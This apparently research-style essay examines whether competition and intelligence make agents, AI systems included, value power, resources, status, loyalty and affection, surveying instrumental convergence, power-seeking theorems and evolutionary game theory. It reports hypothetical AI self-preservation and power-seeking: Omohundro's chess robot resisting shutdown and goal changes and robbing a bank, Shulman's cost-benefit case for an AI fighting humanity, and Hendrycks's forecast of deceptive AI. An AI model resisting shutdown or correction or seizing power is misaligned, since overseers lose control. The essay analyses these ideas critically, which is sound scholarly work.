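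If Millidge is right, empathy owes little to the particular history of primates, and other learning systems might acquire it if they represent others as similar to themselves. Byrnes argues that it requires a specific inherited mechanism. They disagree about how fast learning removes the spillover, which neither of them measured. Byrnes's argument is stronger in one respect, because people keep caring about others even after decades of experience that someone else's eating does not relieve their own hunger.

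In his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and starts out with random connections, and a steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows genetic instructions and contains the innate drives. Genes cannot specify in advance which pattern of activity in the cortex will come to represent a friend or an insult, so his theory has to explain how an innate reaction becomes linked to such a pattern. Byrnes suggests that simple built-in detectors, such as those for certain sights, train other circuits to predict when the reaction is due.

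Byrnes illustrates the need for this in *Social drives 1* (2025) with a spider. A genome can build in a dislike of seeing a large spider, but it has no direct way to detect that the animal merely knows one is nearby. If the brain produced the unpleasant signal only at the sight of the spider, the animal would learn to stop the signal by closing its eyes. So the innate reaction has to extend to the thought of a spider. Byrnes thinks our innate reactions to a friend's suffering similarly extend to friends who are far away.

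Byrnes proposes that a single brain circuit produces much of human social feeling. In his account, the circuit's effect depends on whether we see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about us.

| The other person is | Not thinking about me | Thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| A friend or someone I admire | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to like and admire me |
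| An enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes traces many behaviors to the drive for approval, including pursuing prestige, wanting to help and obeying social norms. He thinks pride comes from people's ability to reward themselves by imagining how they look to others. He attributes the pursuit of dominance to a different drive. On this theory, the item "status" on Goetz's list has two separate sources in the human brain, and an agent could have one without the other.

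An ordinary reward would not have the same result. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes imagines an owner who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to want to be noticed following the rules but to take no pride in following them. He also expects future AI systems that learn from reward to lack the drive for approval unless programmers deliberately build it in.

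The theory is still speculative. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the groups of neurons that would mark people as friends or enemies, and that several other circuits could have the same effect as the one he proposes. Even if researchers eventually find these neurons, the theory would explain how the brain produces the wish for approval, but not why ancestors with this drive did better than those without it. They probably did better because people who live together for years gain a lot from being liked, and agents made of other materials could gain from it too. Byrnes's expectation about AI does not settle the question, because programmers choose an AI system's rewards, whereas selection shaped ours over a long period of competition.

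### The fragility of value

Byrnes thinks that humans probably have dozens of innate drives, so another creature might share most of them and lack a few. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that even one missing value could matter enormously. His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the desire for variety might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery, but did not care whether it had discovered anything, would go just as wrong by our standards.

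Yudkowsky argued that a successful mind need not dislike repetition. Trying new things is how agents find better ones, but most agents would explore only as long as they expected to gain from it, and then stick with the best option found. Suppose an agent gets 8 points a day from a familiar activity. An untried activity has a 10% chance of being worth 10 points a day and otherwise brings 4. Trying it loses an average of 3.4 points on the first day and gains an average of 0.2 on each later day, so it is worthwhile only if more than 18 days remain. Once the agent has found an activity worth 10 and knows that nothing is better, it has no reason to try another, whereas a person would probably be sick of the activity within a month.

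Soares made the same point about learning in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. An agent that wants to learn must sometimes act the way curious people do, but it need not care about curiosity for its own sake.

The calculation assumes that the activities never change. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that competitors keep changing one another's environment, so minds that stopped exploring would lose. If so, agents would have reason to keep looking for alternatives, which answers part of Yudkowsky's argument. But this doesn't imply that they would enjoy variety where it is useless.

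Yudkowsky's conclusion was also about all possible minds, whereas Goetz's claim concerns only minds that developed under competition. That is a much smaller group, and its members could resemble one another even if possible minds in general do not. Yudkowsky allowed for some convergence among evolved creatures. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just those. In the discussion of the fragility essay, Yudkowsky judged that evolved aliens would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, might well have human-like boredom, and would probably have no sense of humour. These estimates are guesses, but it is sensible to ask about each value separately.

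### The analogy with eyes

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how humans became kind, other species might become kind by another route. Similarly, eyes evolved independently many times, and biologists often put the number at forty or more. The human eye has a history full of accidents. Its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole, which gives each eye a blind spot. Octopus eyes evolved separately and also have a lens and a retina, but their nerve fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells, so they have no blind spot. Someone who studied only the history of the human eye could therefore underestimate how many other lineages would have similar eyes.

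Defenders of contingency can reply that eyes solve a fixed physical problem, so a good lens remains good whatever other animals use. Social problems are different because the best way to behave depends on how everyone else behaves, as with the two opposite rules about which arrival gives way. Suppose a society has to settle ten such matters independently, each with two equally good answers. Two species that settled them by chance would agree on five on average, and on all ten only once in 1,024 cases.

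This reply is a strong argument against the idea that other species would share our particular norms, but a weaker one against convergence in general. All 1,024 societies would have some settled rule about who gives way, and their members would have reason to learn it and to notice when others broke it. Similarly, insect eyes use many small lenses and scallop eyes use mirrors, but both let the animal see. The reply also depends on the alternatives being equally good and equally easy to reach, which may not be true of honesty and deceit.

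Independent origins are easier to count for eyes than for minds, though even the forty origins of eyes were not completely independent. Many animals inherited similar light-sensitive proteins, and some of the genes that control eye development, from common ancestors. Social animals on Earth likewise inherited much of their nervous systems from common ancestors, so similar feelings in two species may come partly from that shared inheritance. Only one surviving lineage has reached human intelligence.

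## The case that competition and intelligence favour only power and resources

Half of Goetz's list seems to depend much less on the history of one lineage than affection and boredom might. An agent that wants anything can usually get more of it if it has more resources and power, and if nobody can stop it or change its aims, which is roughly what independence means for a firm. But loyalty, alliances and status make sense only among other agents. A third view therefore accepts Goetz's claim for resources, independence and power, but rejects it for the rest. It combines an argument about what any intelligent agent needs with an argument about what competition removes.

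### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He assumes only that a system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.

A robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games. It has a reason to rob a bank, because money would buy chess books and tutors. If its owner wants it to play checkers as well, it has a reason to resist, because it would then play less chess. Nothing in its goal counts against theft or murder. Omohundro (2013) concluded in *Rational agents have universal drives* that it would behave like a "paranoid human sociopath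 fixated on chess".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) separated two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. (Like Yudkowsky's argument about boredom, this concerns all possible minds, so it doesn't contradict Goetz.) The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same means, such as survival, resources and better technology. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as having exactly 32 paper clips, could keep using resources to check that it has 32, as long as it has no better use for them.

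Bostrom disliked the word "drive", pointing out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return but nobody has a drive to do it. The drives Omohundro describes are instrumental values, since his chess robot wants electricity only so that it can play chess.

The chess robot would seek resources even without rivals. A machine alone on an empty planet, calculating as many digits of pi as it could, would still seek energy and spare parts. This weakens Goetz's argument from corporations. Firms may seek resources, power and independence because they have goals and are good at pursuing them, whether or not they face competition. Loyalty, alliances and status are better evidence that competition shapes values.

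Competition can add a value as well as remove one. An agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that harms the agent itself, and let its rivals see the change so that they leave it alone. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, credits this idea to the researcher Carl Shulman, and it is close to Millidge's account of anger. It works only if the rivals have good reason to believe that the agent has really changed.

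### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put part of this reasoning into mathematics. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and follows an optimal policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They asked which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning the rewards.

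Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or go through a door and settle in any of nine rooms. It cares only about where it ends up, and no two of the ten outcomes are equally good. It should shut down only if shutdown is the best of the ten. If we assign any ten different rewards to these outcomes in every possible order, shutdown is best in one tenth of the assignments. In the other nine tenths, the agent should go through the door.

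The general proof relies on swapping rewards. Suppose one part of the environment contains a copy of a smaller part, plus some further options. If an assignment of rewards favours the smaller part, swapping the rewards between that part and its copy gives an assignment that favours the larger part. So at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the larger part as favour the smaller one.

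Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to obtain reward across a range of possible goals. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state averages a reward of 1/2 per step, while an agent that can settle in the better of two states averages 2/3. They also apply their results to Pac-Man, where staying alive helps an agent achieve most possible goals, including those unrelated to the game's score.

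"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. It only conjectures that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and it acknowledges that there is not yet a formal understanding of when seeking power takes power away from other agents. So the mathematics gives good support to the idea that agents will want to survive, but much less to the idea that they will want to dominate.

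### Wanting power and pursuing it

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of being a billionaire, which would help with most plans, but trying to become one isn't worth it for someone who values the time more than the money. Similarly, a robot whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible would do worse by gathering resources first, because the milk would arrive later.

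Gallow proved that an agent whose desires are chosen at random is equally likely to prefer either option in a single choice between two. With more options or a series of choices, the agent is biased towards plans that leave less to chance, towards preserving its present desires, and towards choices that lead to further choices.

The last of these resembles the result about keeping options open, but it is not a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that picks a whole plan and sticks to it will usually start by risking its life.

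Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the convergence thesis. Tarsney measures an agent's power by which outcomes it can bring about and with what probabilities. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it, and may accept some risk to get it. But in practice, one option seldom offers everything another does.

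Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth is certain to get one it likes with A, but has only a five in six chance with B. An agent that likes only one outcome has a one in three chance of getting it with A and a one in two chance with B. So neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict an agent's choice without knowing its goals.

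Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents that could gain almost absolute power. It may predict little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet life. Goetz had such a world in mind. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, similarly argued that an AI system unsure of defeating humanity would have less reason to try, and that its decision depends mainly on how much it expects to gain from cooperating compared with fighting. If victory is worth 100, cooperation 40 and defeat 0, fighting makes sense only when the chance of victory is above 40%.

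The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people can value power without pursuing it by any means available. Most people want money, but many would not rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and about fairness. Omohundro's chess robot robs the bank because it cares about nothing but chess. His example assumes an agent without scruples, so it cannot show that intelligent agents will lack them.

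Thorstad also doubts that counting possible goals can predict how agents will behave. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. We could then make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much alike and stay out, the number of available states is a poor predictor of what it will do.

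An agent could not easily have had the shuffled goals either. Thorstad says he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that it is not by luck that he has this preference rather than the opposite one. This seems right, so we need to know how agents get their goals. Turner and colleagues' model does not include that process, and in living things selection is a large part of it.

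These criticisms don't refute the basic point about usefulness, but they show that it implies little about an agent's other values. An agent that loved its friends would also want power, partly to protect them. To conclude that agents will want power and not much else, we need a reason to think their other values would disappear.

### Costly values

The writer Scott Alexander argues in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) that when agents compete hard for one thing and can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value, those who make the sacrifice displace those who don't. In one of his examples, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. As their numbers grow, food runs short. Some rats give up art to search for food, and they outbreed the artists until no art is left, even though all the rats may have been happier before.

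A value can become rare even if it reduces its holders' growth only slightly. Suppose that for every 100 successors left by agents without the value, the same number of agents with it leave 99. If 99% of the population hold the value at first, there are 99 holders for each non-holder. This ratio shrinks by 1% every generation, and 99 × 0.99ⁿ reaches 1 when *n* is about 460. Holders are then half of the population, and after another 460 generations they are 1%. If holders left 10% fewer successors, they would fall to half in about 44 generations, and if they left 0.1% fewer, in about 4,600.

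At 25 years per generation, 460 human generations would take about 11,500 years, roughly as long as people have farmed. Programs that produced a new generation every day would take about fifteen months. The calculation assumes that the disadvantage stays the same and that successors always inherit their predecessors' values. People also learn values from others, so a disadvantageous value could persist if its holders won enough converts.

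Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection, since they differ from one another, new versions build on old ones, and companies abandon those that do badly. Competition also pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to the most effective agents. He expects these agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

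### Values that pay and values that breeders choose

The arithmetic changes if a value has benefits as well as drawbacks. Suppose loyalty reduces an agent's growth by 1% through missed opportunities but increases it by 2% through reliable allies. Loyal agents then have a net advantage of about 1%, which would take them from 1% of the population to half in about 460 generations. In Alexander's story, the rats' art disappears because it doesn't help them compete. It might have survived if it had attracted mates or held groups together. Millidge makes this kind of argument in reply to Alexander, since he thinks many human values help agents cooperate.

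Boudry (2025) gives another reply in *The Selfish Machine*, summarising a paper written with the philosopher Simon Friederich. They accept that AI systems meet the conditions for selection but deny that this will make them selfish. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet most are friendly, because breeders decide which dogs reproduce and do not want dogs that bite. Boudry thinks AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, since people choose which ones to develop and release.

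Fierce competition between companies need not make their products dangerous either. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers insist on it. Boudry applies the same argument to rival governments, which don't want an AI that might turn on its makers.

Breeding differs from blind selection, but it is a limited safeguard. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Darwin observed that breeders can act only on "external and visible characters", so people breeding AI agents may fail to notice one that only appears friendly. Human control also weakens as AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors. Boudry agrees that superintelligent systems could well develop a desire to dominate if they competed in a truly Darwinian environment, where the most ruthless survived and reproduced. Boudry and Hendrycks therefore disagree mainly about whether AI development resembles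 blind competition.

### Competing now and spending later

Far-sighted agents might also keep values other than power and resources by waiting to act on them. An agent that loves art could put everything into growth for now, as a rival with no interest in art would, and enjoy art once it was secure. Its share of the population would not fall, because selection cannot remove a value that makes no difference to how well an agent competes. Some people who write about the very long-term future expect advanced AI systems to do this. Competition would then stop shaping values, and the values of the first such systems would last.

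But competition may never end, and an agent that always puts off making art makes no more of it than an agent that doesn't care about art.

The agent must also make sure that its successors still love art when the time comes. It has to test each new design and reject promising ones whose values it cannot verify. A rival that is happy for its successors to prosper whatever they want can skip the tests and copy itself freely. If the tests reduce growth by 1%, the earlier calculation applies again, and the careful agents fall from 99% of the population to half in about 460 generations.

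Skipping the tests may not preserve the value for long either. If 0.5% of successors lose it in each generation, only about 10% of the agent's descendants will still have it after 460 generations. But with these figures, an agent that skips the tests still has more successors with the value (99.5 out of 100, on average) than an agent that tests, which has only 99 successors. Competition may therefore favour agents that take some care to pass on their values but do not insist on perfection.

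Exact copying could make values easy to preserve, at least in programs that store their goals separately from everything else. It helps less when the successor is a new design. Competition's future influence on values may therefore depend on how hard it is to verify a new mind's values, which nobody yet knows. If it is hard, the agents that do best may care mainly that their successors flourish. That concern, which many human parents share, is a little different from wanting power for themselves.

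### Power without affection

If competition and intelligence favour only power and resources, intelligent agents under heavy competition should gather resources, resist control and seek power, whatever their design. They should keep allies while the alliance is useful, but have no loyalty or affection beyond that. Millidge would also expect other values, including something like friendship, wherever his six conditions hold. Yudkowsky and Byrnes would expect such agents to seek resources too, but would expect any affection, or any drive unknown to us, to depend on the agents' design and history.

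The difference should be clearest when an ally stops being useful. Suppose Ann and Bea have shared prizes for years, and Bea becomes too weak to help. If Ann cares only about power, she should leave Bea at once for a new ally, Cal, unless others would see it and trust her less.

Human beings are a difficulty for this view because they have always competed and still feel a great deal of affection. The species is about 300,000 years old, or some 12,000 generations of 25 years. An inherited value that consistently reduced its carriers' surviving offspring by even 0.1%, on balance, would have fallen from 99% of the population to well under 1% in that time. So if affection is inherited, it has probably either helped people reproduce or hindered them very little.

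## Whether a value that pays is also valued for its own sake

People may feel affection because it helped their ancestors reproduce, but that is not why they keep their friends. An agent that felt nothing could treat its allies well too, because it had worked out that they are useful. If competition produces only agents like that, it produces friendly behaviour without friendship, and Goetz's claim holds only in its weakest version.

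One commenter on Millidge's talk made this objection by drawing two distinctions. An agent may care about a friend for the friend's own sake, or it may act as a friend because that serves some other goal. In the second case, it may work out the advantage each time, or it may follow a habit it adopted long ago because the habit served that goal. The commenter thought Millidge had conflated the two distinctions by treating human values as rules that save us from calculating. An agent will drop such a rule when it stops serving the goal, even though the rule looks like a lasting value.

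As a child, for example, the commenter habitually asked their parents for lifts, but stopped almost as soon as it was no longer useful. The commenter also used the same kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when someone suggested a better one. Changing habits like these doesn't take great intelligence. An ally who is loyal out of habit will therefore betray you when betrayal benefits them, perhaps a little later than an ally who calculates every time. The commenter didn't count either ally's loyalty as "real friendship".

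These are all habits that one person learned for a purpose. Inherited drives, such as a liking for sugar, are much harder to drop, and the commenter agreed that they are robust. So the objection does not rule out competition building in real concern for others.

In reply, Millidge conceded that cooperation might be a common outcome of competition but not ultimately match the values we think of as good. The remaining claim is about cooperation and doesn't imply that agents will care about each other. But if competition did produce goodness among humans, something must have made selection favour real concern for others over self-interest combined with good judgement about when to be nice.

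Another commenter remarked that people partly merge their goals with those of friends and family, as if they gave each friend's or relative's welfare some fraction of the weight they give their own. Economists have worked on a theory of this for more than thirty years, though the commenter knew of no useful one.

### Feelings that others can see

The economist Robert Frank gave an early version of this argument in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Business partners often have chances to cheat without being discovered. Repeated dealings and reputation give no protection against this, because the victim never learns of it. An agent that only calculates its own gain will take these chances, so nobody who understands it will want it as a partner. Someone who would feel too guilty to cheat misses those occasional gains but is offered partnerships that the calculating agent cannot get.

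Frank's argument requires that others can recognise the feeling and that it is hard to fake, as blushing is. It also requires the feeling to be sincere, because a person who is honest only for the sake of the partnerships would still steal when it was safe.

A simple game shows how this could work. Two people meet once, and each can give up 1 point to give the other 4. Two helpers get 3 points each, and two non-helpers get nothing. When a helper meets a non-helper, the helper loses 1 and the non-helper gains 4. If nobody can tell who is who, non-helpers always do better by 1 point. If everyone can tell without giving up any points, helpers choose each other and get 3 each, while non-helpers are left with each other and get nothing.

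Judging character takes some effort in practice. Suppose a check is always right but lowers a helper's payoff by 1, so that a helper who checks gets 2. If a fraction *h* of the population are helpers, one who doesn't check averages 4*h* − 1, which is more than 2 when *h* is above three quarters. Helpers therefore stop checking when *h* is above that level, which lets non-helpers gain on them, and check when it is below, which makes non-helpers lose ground. The population settles at about 75% helpers, so on Frank's argument we should expect honest people and cheats to coexist.

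Fakes are the main threat to this arrangement. A rare cheat who could pass the check by faking the right signs would get 4, minus whatever it loses by faking, while a helper who checks gets 2. Faking will therefore spread unless it reduces the cheat's payoff by more than 2. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), an economics paper, describes two models of this problem. In Hopkins's model, the kind act is itself the signal, because it requires a sacrifice and wins the giver better partners. In Heller and Mohlin's model, preferences evolve together with the ability to deceive others about them.

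Guilt is only one of the feelings that can commit an agent in this way. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, argue that commitment can explain honesty, sincerity, anger and vengefulness, even without repeated meetings or any special pattern in who meets whom. They look at games in which one player moves after the other. Suppose Ann divides 10 between herself and Bea, and neither gets anything if Bea refuses. If Bea cares only about money, she will accept 1, so Ann offers 1. If Ann can see that Bea would angrily refuse anything less than 4, Ann offers 4. Bea's anger would cost her money if Ann offered less, but Ann doesn't, so Bea ends up with 3 more than she would have without it.

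*A commitment account of norm externalisation* extends the idea to moral rules that people regard as binding on everyone. On this account, as human groups grew larger, older ways of showing commitment worked less well and the choice of partner mattered more. Holding such a rule signalled that a person could be trusted, and pressing others to follow it gave that person some protection against being the only one who did.

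These arguments support dispositions that hold even when breaking them would benefit the agent. The commenter's habits can't be relied on in that case. But the arguments don't show that the disposition must be affection. A firm can bind itself with a contract without feeling anything, although a contract is little use against cheating that no court could detect. Frank's argument is about that kind of cheating, so it gives sincere motives a role that contracts cannot easily fill.

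### Visible and hidden motives

Economists later put the question in a more general form. In their models, agents inherit preferences, which may be selfish, kind, spiteful or anything else. Agents act on these preferences, and those that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Güth and Yaari introduced this approach in 1992, and *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) credits them and Frank with starting the field.

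One of Alger's examples shows that visible motives need not favour kindness. Two people fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort *x* and the other *y*, the first gets (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*², because each person's fishing leaves less for the other. If both care only about their own catch, each puts in 4 and gets 16. Suppose instead that one of them is spiteful, and subtracts half of the other's payoff from their own when deciding what to do. The spiteful person fishes harder, at about 4.52. The other expects this and cuts back to about 3.87, so the spiteful person gets 16.02, slightly more than the 16 each gets when neither is spiteful.

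The result reverses if effort helps the other person, as it often does in teamwork. Changing the formula to (10 + *y*/2)*x* − *x*² makes each person's work raise the return on the other's. The table shows the payoff to a rare newcomer in a selfish population. A kind newcomer adds half of the other's payoff to their own when deciding how hard to work.

| Rare newcomer | Lake, motives visible | Lake, motives hidden | Teamwork, motives visible | Teamwork, motives hidden |
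|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 16.00 | 16.00 | 44.44 | 44.44 |
| Spiteful | 16.02 | 15.75 | 43.08 | 43.75 |
| Kind | 15.46 | 15.75 | 44.47 | 43.75 |

When motives are visible, spite spreads at the lake because it frightens other fishers off, and kindness spreads in the team because it encourages colleagues to work harder. Alger reports a proof by Heifetz and colleagues that, in a wide class of games, there is some visible alternative that a purely selfish population cannot resist. Visibility therefore favours caring about something besides one's own payoff, though this may mean wanting others to do worse.

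Firms can use the same trick when they know each other's contracts with managers, because the contracts in effect show them each other's motives. In a model by Fershtman and Judd, two firms compete by deciding how much to produce. An owner earns more by rewarding the manager for sales as well as profits. The manager then pursues sales at some expense to profit, which commits the firm to producing more, and its rival responds by producing less.

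If motives are hidden, the advantage disappears. A stranger at the lake expects an ordinary selfish person and puts in 4 whatever the newcomer is like, and the best reply to 4 is also 4. A spiteful newcomer puts in 4.5 and a kind one 3.5, and each gets 15.75 instead of 16. The feeling no longer affects anyone else's behaviour, so it only leads its owner away from the most profitable choice. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya worked out the general theory for games with a finite number of options in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When motives are private and pairs meet at random, selection favours agents who behave as if they cared only about their own payoff.

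The commenter's worry is strongest when strangers compete hard and cannot tell one another's motives, because those conditions give an advantage to agents that act on a value only when it benefits them.

### Like meets like

But pairs seldom form entirely at random. Relatives spend time together, and people tend to work with others from the same place, profession or religion. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) asked which preferences would survive if agents could not see each other's motives but met their own kind more often than by chance.

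The preferences that came out of their mathematics are a mixture of self-interest and a simple moral test. An agent gives some weight *k*, between 0 and 1, to the payoff it would get if everyone did as it does, and the remaining weight to its actual payoff. In symbols, if π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from doing *x* when the other does *y*, the agent maximises

(1 − *k*) π(*x*, *y*) + *k* π(*x*, *x*).

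An agent with *k* = 0 is selfish, and one with *k* = 1 follows something like Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow.

In the helping game, helping lowers Ann's own payoff by *c*, whatever Bea does, and raises Bea's by *b*. But if everyone did as Ann does, helping would raise Ann's payoff from 0 to *b* − *c*. Giving these two changes in her payoff weights of 1 − *k* and *k*, her overall gain from helping is −(1 − *k*)*c* + *k*(*b* − *c*), which simplifies to *kb* − *c*, so she helps when *kb* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 4, she helps if *k* is above one quarter.

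Selection determines how large *k* becomes. Let *r* be the chance that someone with a rare preference meets another person who has it, because people with the same preference tend to meet. A few helpers in a population of non-helpers then get 4*r* − 1 on average, while the non-helpers get almost nothing, so the helpers spread if *r* is above one quarter. In a population of helpers, who get 3 each, a rare non-helper gets 4(1 − *r*) on average, which is less than 3 under the same condition. This is the kin selection rule again, with *r* in place of relatedness. An agent whose *k* equals *r* helps exactly when helping gives those who share its preference a net gain on average.

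Favours of different sizes can determine *k* exactly, but a single game cannot, because every agent with *k* above one quarter acts the same way in it. Suppose *r* is 0.3. An agent with *k* = 0.5 will also help when the benefit is only 2.5, because half of 2.5 is more than 1, but the average return is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, so it loses 0.25 each time. An agent with *k* = 0.1 refuses to help when the benefit is 4 and misses an average gain of 0.2. An agent with *k* = 0.3 avoids the loss by refusing when the benefit is 2.5, and gets the gain by helping when it is 4.

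Alger and Weibull calculate *r* for several kinds of pair. A child with a rare moral value probably got it from one parent, so a sibling has an even chance of having it too, whether children inherit the value through genes or pick it up from their parents. For business partners, they imagine a class of 100 students in which new teaching changes the ethics of 40, and half of all graduates go into business with a classmate. The chance that an affected student's partner is also affected is 39/99 × 1/2, or about 0.2.

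| Pair | *r*, and so *k* | Average gain from helping when *c* = 1 and *b* = 4 | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full siblings | 1/2 | 1 | Helping |
| Half-siblings | 1/4 | 0 | Neither |
| Business partners in the example | about 0.2 | about −0.2 | Not helping |
| Strangers who meet at random | 0 | −1 | Not helping |

The same weight makes agents less aggressive in Hawk-Dove. In the earlier example, selfish agents play hawk 20% of the time, but agents with *k* = 1/2 do so less than 7% of the time and agents with *k* = 1 never do.

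The agents in this model meet once, cannot see each other's motives and have no reputation to protect. Self-interest would never lead them to help, yet above the threshold they do. Selection can therefore favour helping that brings the individual helper nothing, which answers the commenter's main point. But if people can recognise members of their own group, Alger and Weibull expect them to be moral towards fellow members and selfish towards everyone else. Similarly, a person may be generous at home but selfish in the market.

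### Duty and affection

Even so, an agent that asks what would happen if everyone did as it does is not quite a friend. Alger and Weibull illustrate this with a visitor to a country where people fail to coordinate. For example, two people might have to split cooking and cleaning. If they choose different jobs, the cook gets 2 and the cleaner gets 1, but if they choose the same job, both get nothing. Everyone in this country insists on cooking.

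A selfish visitor cleans, which earns the visitor 1 and the host 2. A visitor with *k* = 1, the most moral kind, reasons that tossing a coin would be best if everyone followed the same rule. It therefore tosses a coin, which leaves the host with an average of only 1, so hosts would prefer the selfish visitor. An altruist would also clean, because it cares about the host's actual payoff.

An altruist is closer to what the commenter meant by real friendship. In the helping game, an agent that counts the other's payoff at a fraction *a* of its own gains 4*a* − 1 by helping, so it helps only if *a* is above one quarter. The same threshold applies to the moral agent's *k*, so we can't tell from this game which preference selection would favour. Alger and Weibull present their result as favouring morality, but Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen argue in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (2023)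 that altruists do at least as well.

Part of their criticism is that Alger and Weibull's definition of stability has a loophole. It counts a preference as stable if it does better than its rivals in every equilibrium, so a preference passes automatically when there is no equilibrium, without any payoffs being compared. Akdeniz and colleagues found a game where this happens, then repaired the definition by letting agents choose at random between actions. There are two ways to do this. In the first, moral agents and altruists behave differently, and altruists can invade a moral population, but moral agents can't invade an altruistic one. In the second, moral agents resist invasion, but every equilibrium among them is also an equilibrium among altruists, so the contrast between the two almost disappears.

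This dispute does not undermine the case for built-in concern. If anything, it makes that concern look more like ordinary affection. Neither side can show what such an agent would feel, because selection in these models acts only on behaviour. An agent that helped its siblings by a fixed rule would do as well as one that loved them, if the two agents always acted alike. If value is defined so that it does not require feeling, the fixed rule could count as an intrinsic value too.

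### When competition favours intrinsic concern

These models all include competition, because preferences that bring lower payoffs always lose ground, and intelligence, because agents find the best way to satisfy their preferences. Yet the survivors may be selfish, spiteful, altruistic or moral, so competition and intelligence alone do not determine whether agents will care about others for their own sake. Selection favours such concern if others can see it and respond well to it, or if those who have it meet one another often enough. Goetz's claim about drives needs to include at least one of these conditions.

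Neither condition mentions flesh or neurons, which fits Goetz's view, but what an agent is made of affects whether they hold. People's faces show some of what they feel, and children grow up with siblings who share many of their genes and much of their upbringing. A program that mostly dealt with exact copies of itself would have an *r* close to 1 and could evolve great generosity towards them and none towards anyone else.

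The conditions can also fail after the values have evolved. One commenter on Millidge's talk thought that people are exploitable because they tend to cooperate more than is in their interest, and that this tendency would collapse once they faced selfish, flexible agents that copied themselves quickly. The theory would support that concern if these agents hid their motives and mixed freely with people.

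Millidge expected many human values to lose their purpose if minds became easy to inspect. Frank's argument is more hopeful, because it implies that sincere loyalty could then be worth more than ever. An agent could no longer hide a plan to desert its allies at the right moment, and if it could alter its own values, it might do best to become an agent that would not desert them.

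## Evidence from firms and states

Corporations are the only evidence Goetz gave for the claim. They support it only if they behave as if they held the six values, and if competition explains this behavior better than the fact that they are made up of people. Of the six values, status, loyalty and alliances are the most informative, since almost any agent with a goal would seek the other three.

### Status among investment banks

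*A Status-Based Model of Market Competition* (Podolny 1992) defines a producer's status as how good others in the market think its products are compared with its rivals'. Status follows actual quality only loosely. In Podolny's model, a high-status producer can supply goods of the same quality at a lower cost than its rivals, and may also be able to charge more for them. A well-known bank, for instance, needs to do less to persuade investors that a bond issue is sound.

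Podolny tested the model on investment banks, which underwrite a company's new securities by buying them and selling them on to investors. He measured each bank's status by its position in newspaper advertisements for deals, which listed the participating banks in order of rank. The prices the banks charged for underwriting supported the model.

High status also limits the business a bank can take on, because low-status business changes how others see it. Podolny (2005) notes in *Status Signals* that leading investment banks avoided junk bonds for years despite the potential profits, and that elite jewellers are similarly reluctant to sell turquoise.

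A bank that refuses to sell junk bonds to protect its status may be doing so to make money. Suppose its status saves it $2 million on each of 50 deals a year, and selling junk bonds would bring in $60 million but destroy that status. The bank would lose $100 million to gain $60 million, so it should refuse even if it cares only about profit. If junk bonds brought in $150 million, only a bank that valued status for its own sake would still refuse. Podolny's model explains the refusal by costs and revenue, without assuming that banks value status for its own sake.

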